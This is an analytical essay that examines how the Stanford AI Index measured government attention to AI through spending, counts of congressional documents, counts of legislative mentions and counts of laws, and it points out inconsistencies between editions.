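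The US total in the 2026 edition is $20.4 billion in contracts and grants for 2013–24. A summary by Sysart divides this into $15.9 billion of grants, $3.9 billion of contracts and $650 million of other transaction agreements. Including grants makes sense for a measure of attention, because a government supports AI as much by funding university research as by buying AI software. But because grants were added, the $20.4 billion can't be compared with the $1.8 billion in the 2021 chapter, even as annual averages.

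The old and new contract figures are easier to compare, and they differ greatly. Bloomberg Government found $3.76 billion of AI contracts in FY 2020 and FY 2021 alone, almost as much as the total for twelve years under the new method. Either the old keywords matched many contracts that had little to do with AI, as the editors had warned, or the new method misses many AI contracts. The defence department's share is similar in both, at 76% of contracts in the 2021 chapter and 74% of contracts and other transaction agreements in the newer data.

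The 2025 AI Index put US private investment in AI at $109.1 billion for 2024 alone, more than five times the public total for twelve years. Although investors mostly buy stakes in companies while most of the public money goes to research grants, the comparison helps to explain why companies produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024. It is less useful for judging how much attention the government was paying to AI, because a government may leave companies to build AI and concentrate on regulating them.

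### Money as evidence of attention

The share of a budget that goes to AI is a better guide to priorities than the number of times officials mention it, because a budget has to divide a limited sum. A senator can praise AI, quantum computing and rural broadband in one speech without choosing between them. For FY 2021, the administration requested $6.5 billion for all the computing research that NITRD coordinates, of which $1.5 billion, or 23%, was for civilian AI research. An enacted budget also has the agreement of Congress, which a speech doesn't need.

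Keyword totals depend on the terms agencies use, and even official terms can change. On a recent page, NITRD calls its AI working group, formed in 2018, the "Super Intelligence R&D" group and labels its spending dashboard "SI". If agencies adopted the same wording in their budgets, a search for "artificial intelligence" would show a fall in spending even if only the name had changed.

Spending also doesn't measure government attention that costs little. A law that bans police from using face recognition may take up months of a legislature's time but add almost nothing to the budget.

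Secrecy is a more serious limit. The civilian figures in the 2021 chapter leave out defence and intelligence research for reasons of national security, and the defence and contract totals cover only unclassified work. The National Security Agency and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, are members of NITRD, but NITRD's AI totals exclude classified research. The Pentagon would be most likely to classify the AI programmes it considered most important, and moving a large one into its classified budget would lower the published totals even if government spending stayed the same.

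## The counts of AI mentions in legislatures

The chapter's third measure covers what legislators say and write about AI, using two separate counts. Bloomberg Government counted documents (bills, committee reports and CRS reports), while the McKinsey Global Institute counted mentions in the proceedings of three legislatures. For the United States, McKinsey searched the Congressional Record, the official record of what is said and done on the floor of Congress.

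The AI Index's list of takeaways adds to the confusion by reporting that mentions of AI "in congressional record" had more than tripled. That figure comes from Bloomberg Government's documents, most of which never appear in the Congressional Record. McKinsey's search of the Record itself found much slower growth.

### Documents in the US Congress

Bloomberg Government found 486 documents mentioning AI in the 116th Congress (2019–20) and 149 in the 115th (2017–18). On this basis, Stanford HAI called the 116th "the most AI-focused congressional session in history", although the series only starts in 2001.

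Of the 486 documents, 173 were bills, 70 were committee reports and 243, exactly half, were CRS reports, which are staff briefings. A briefing suggests that members want to know about AI, or that the staff expect them to, but a bill is stronger evidence that anyone in Congress wants to act.

The number of documents grew less if CRS reports are excluded. The 149 documents of the 115th Congress divide into groups of 66, 44 and 39. If CRS reports were the largest group, the other documents grew from 83 to 243, or 2.9 times. If they were the smallest, the others grew from 110 to 243, or 2.2 times. In either case, the combined number of bills and committee reports less than tripled, and CRS reports grew faster.

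Some of the growth in CRS reports may come from a change in how they were published. In March 2018 Congress passed a law requiring CRS reports to be made public, and the Library of Congress opened a website for them that September, a few months before the 115th Congress ended. If this made Bloomberg Government's collection more complete, its count would have risen even if CRS staff wrote no more about AI than before. The effect may be small, since commercial services had been collecting and selling CRS reports for years. Stanford HAI doesn't mention the change, so the count without CRS reports is safer to use.

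The count also gives every document the same weight, so a bill entirely about AI counts as much as a long defence bill with a single clause on it. The chapter describes the 70 committee reports as "reports on AI", but one keyword was enough for a report to qualify. One proposal can also add several documents to the count, for example a House bill, an identical Senate bill, a committee report and a CRS briefing.

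The chapter also does not compare the count with everything else Congress produced. Members introduce well over 10,000 bills in a two-year Congress, so the 173 that mentioned AI were less than 2% of the total. The 116th Congress may well have been the most AI-focused so far while spending very little of its time on AI.

### Floor proceedings in three countries

McKinsey's US count was about 90 in 2017, 92 in 2018, 120 in 2019 and 129 in 2020. The 2019–20 total was only about 37% higher than the 2017–18 total.

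| US count | 2017–18 | 2019–20 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All documents (Bloomberg Government) | 149 | 486 | 3.3 times |
| Documents without CRS reports | 83–110 | 243 | 2.2–2.9 times |
| Floor proceedings (McKinsey) | About 182 | 249 | 1.4 times |

Part of the gap comes from the search terms, since Bloomberg Government used a dozen keywords and McKinsey only "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning". Floor time is also much scarcer than documents, because a chamber can debate only one subject at a time while staff can write many briefings at once. The floor count is therefore probably the better guide to how much of its attention Congress as a whole gave to AI, and it shows a modest rise.

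It also contradicts the claim in the chapter's text that congressional interest in AI "has continued to accelerate in 2020". Floor mentions rose by 28 in 2019 and by nine in 2020, so growth slowed. The document count can't show whether growth sped up or slowed in 2020, because it combines both years of each Congress.

McKinsey counted 283 mentions in the British Parliament in 2020, more than twice the American figure. Much of this difference could come from the counting rules. In the United States, each count is an event in the Congressional Record, such as a debate or the reading of a bill, however many people use the phrase. In Britain and Canada, each count is a single speaker's remark. If three members use "artificial intelligence" in a debate and the first uses it again after the others have spoken, that is one mention under the American rule and four under the British one. McKinsey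 also searched for its two phrases separately and added the results, so a speech that contains both counts twice in any of the countries.

The searches covered different bodies as well. The British search covered the Commons, the Lords, committees and Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber for members of the Commons. The American search covered both houses and the "Extensions of Remarks", where members of the House can insert statements they never delivered. It didn't cover committee hearings. The Canadian search covered only the House of Commons, where the yearly total never passed 38 and fell in 2020. The three totals can't show which legislature paid most attention to AI, although each can be compared with its own earlier years.

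Even those comparisons have a problem, because McKinsey didn't count the abbreviation "AI". A member who said only "AI" and never the full phrase added nothing to the count. More speakers probably did this as the abbreviation became familiar, so the count may understate growth. Counting the abbreviation would have brought in false matches, such as debates on avian influenza, which is also shortened to "AI".

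### The pandemic as a test

Mentions of AI by central banks fell 78%, from 1,020 in 2019 to 225 in 2020. Central bankers' interest in AI is very unlikely to have fallen that much in a year, so the drop shows how far such a count can fall when a crisis dominates the agenda.

The legislatures went through the same pandemic, but American and British mentions of AI still rose, perhaps partly because legislatures deal with many subjects at once, including defence and research budgets that mention AI every year. The pandemic may have slowed the growth in mentions on the floor of Congress in 2020.

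The central bank data are also the least reliable in this part of the chapter. The chapter lists Sweden's central bank twice, and two of the four examples it uses to illustrate the count don't fit. One is a Chinese system that gives diplomats foreign policy suggestions, which is unrelated to central banking. The other is a set of guidelines from the Dutch central bank, a bank that isn't in the chart.

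### Mentions as a headline

Stanford HAI kept using legislative mentions of AI in its headlines after the 2021 edition. Its *AI Index Report 2023* (2023) included the headline "Policymaker interest in AI is on the rise", based partly on mentions in 81 countries having grown nearly 6.5 times since 2016. However, mentions had fallen by 13% in the most recent year.

Outside readers drew stronger conclusions. *The State of AI Governance and Diversity* (2024), a post on the legal blog Data Privacy and Security Insider, said AI was "clearly a priority" for legislators, citing over 800 mentions in US congressional records from 2016 to 2023. The exact figure was 868, or about two a week. That is a small number for two chambers with hundreds of members, and it is weak evidence of priorities without similar figures for other subjects.

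### Bills proposed and bills passed

Congress passed very few of the AI bills counted. In its 2022 edition, Stanford HAI found that members proposed 130 federal AI bills in 2021, up from one in 2015, but that only three, or 2%, became law that year.

The 2% figure slightly understates Congress's record, since a bill proposed in the first year of a Congress can still pass in the second. The 2023 edition lists 134 proposals for 2021 and 88 for 2022, with nine bills passed in 2022. Over the whole 117th Congress, 12 laws passed for 222 proposals, or about 5%. Congress passes only a few per cent of bills on any subject, so this rate doesn't suggest that it was especially reluctant to legislate on AI. The rate was lower in 2023, with 181 proposals and one law.

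Counting laws also has a weakness, because Congress often puts AI provisions into larger bills. The defence act of January 2021 contained a large package of AI measures but would count as one law at most.

In 2021, state legislatures passed 26 of their 131 AI bills, or one in five, which was a larger share than Congress passed. The highlights of the 2022 edition, however, give the state rate as one in 50, which is the federal rate.

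### What political scientists count

In *Congress: The Electoral Connection* (1974), David Mayhew argued that members of Congress put much of their effort into activities that help them win re-election. One of these is taking public positions, which can help them even if no policy changes. A member can propose an AI bill without expecting it to pass, then tell voters about it. On this view, the rise from one proposal to 130 shows that AI had gained members' attention, at least as a subject on which they wanted to be seen to act.

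John Kingdon, in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), distinguished the subjects officials take seriously from the shorter list of subjects they are about to decide on. Mentions of AI are at most evidence that it was on the first list. Very few AI bills reached a final vote, which would have put them on the second.

*The Politics of Attention* (2005), by Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner, treats attention as a scarce resource, so more for one subject leaves less for others. Their Policy Agendas Project assigns each congressional hearing since the 1940s to a single main topic. If a witness mentions AI at a hearing on farm subsidies, the hearing still counts under agriculture, whereas a keyword search would count it as AI. Because every hearing has one topic, researchers can also calculate each topic's share of the total. Assigning topics takes far more work than a keyword search,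 but it would have been a much better basis for calling a Congress "AI-focused".

### The counts in later editions

The 2022 edition raised Bloomberg Government's total for the 116th Congress from 486 to 506, a small change compared with the revision of the defence figures. It also reported 295 documents for the first year of the 117th Congress and projected a new record. Doubling one year's figure is a risky way to project the total for a Congress, since members propose many of their bills early. In the 117th, they proposed a third fewer bills in the second year than in the first. The AI Index never reported whether that Congress set a record. In 2023, Stanford HAI stopped counting bills and CRS reports in this series and counted only committee reports, 73 of which mentioned AI in the 117th Congress.

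Mentions of AI in House committee reports are an odd measure of interest in the subject. From 2001 to 2023 the Appropriations Committee had the most mentions, with 52, partly because its reports cover the spending of almost the whole government. The Rules Committee came third with 18, ahead of the committees for commerce and defence. It sets the terms of floor debates, and its reports include the text of amendments, so an amendment that mentions AI can add to its total even if the committee never discussed AI.

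From 2022, the AI Index team replaced McKinsey's count for other countries with its own. It dropped the search term "machine learning", searched for "artificial intelligence" in each country's language, and counted proceedings instead of individual remarks.

| Edition | Countries | Mentions in latest year | Mentions in previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 25 | 1,323 (2021) | – |
| 2023 | 81 | 1,340 (2022) | 1,547 (2021) |
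| 2024 | 80 | 2,175 (2023) | 1,247 (2022) |
| 2025 | 75 | 1,889 (2024) | 1,557 (2023) |

Expanding the count from 25 countries to 81 raised the 2021 figure by only 17%, so a small number of legislatures produce most of the mentions. A change in how the team searched one of them could therefore shift the world total. The 2022 edition reported 22 mentions in Canada for 2021, and the 2023 edition reported 211 for 2022. This ninefold rise seems more likely to come from a new search method than from a change in Canadian politics.

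The largest revision, to the count for 2023, changed the direction of the trend. In 2025, Stanford HAI reported that mentions "keep rising", with an increase of 21.3% to 1,889 in 2024. That increase is measured from 1,557 mentions in 2023, a count the previous edition had put at 2,175. Measured from the older figure, mentions fell by 13%. The new edition covers five fewer countries, but that could explain the 618 mentions removed from the 2023 count only if some of those countries were among the ones with the most mentions.

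The speeches also vary in how much they concern AI. The 2023 edition quotes a Brazilian deputy who listed AI alongside 5G while presenting a bill on remote work for parents, and Kohei Otsuka, a Japanese legislator who argued that AI made new constitutional rights over personal data necessary. Each speech counts as a mention, although only Otsuka proposed doing something about AI.

The 2024 edition handled this problem better in its count of laws, grading each law that mentioned AI by how much of it was about AI. Of the 28 such laws passed across 128 countries in 2023, two were mainly about AI, 18 had significant AI provisions, and eight mentioned it in passing. The edition also separated measures that expand AI from those that restrict it, which the 2021 chapter had counted together. In 2020, four US federal regulations were expansive and one was restrictive, compared with three and ten in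 2023. A plain count of mentions would have shown the growth in activity but not this shift towards restriction.

The 2026 edition measures congressional attention by the number of witnesses at hearings on AI and has no count of mentions. The number of witnesses rose from five in 2017 to 18 in 2022 and 131 in 2023, and was 102 in 2025. Witnesses are a better measure than keywords because a committee has to set aside time to hear them. Stanford HAI describes the growth from 2017 to 2025 as "twentyfold", but that figure depends on an unusually low starting year. The edition's percentages for the 115th Congress (2017–2018) require at least 23 witnesses, so at least 18 must have appeared in 2018, and the number grew less than sixfold from then to 2025.

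Witnesses from industry made up 13% of the total in 2017–18 but 37% in the 119th Congress, which began in 2025. Over the same period, government witnesses fell from 35% of the total to 10%, and academics from 26% to 15%. A count of mentions can't show such shifts because it doesn't distinguish between speakers.

The 2026 edition counts laws only in G20 countries and uses a new source, Digital Policy Alert. The United States passed the most AI laws from 2016 to 2025, with 25, followed by South Korea with 17. The AI Index warns that the number of laws is "not a measure of significance", since one major law can matter more than dozens of narrow ones.

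Their count of US federal regulations shows why the warning matters. It went from 59 in 2024 to 58 in 2025, although the Trump administration had reversed much of its predecessor's policy. One of the 58 was the executive order that replaced President Biden's order on AI safety and told agencies to suspend or rescind conflicting measures, so an instruction to remove AI rules counted as an AI regulation.
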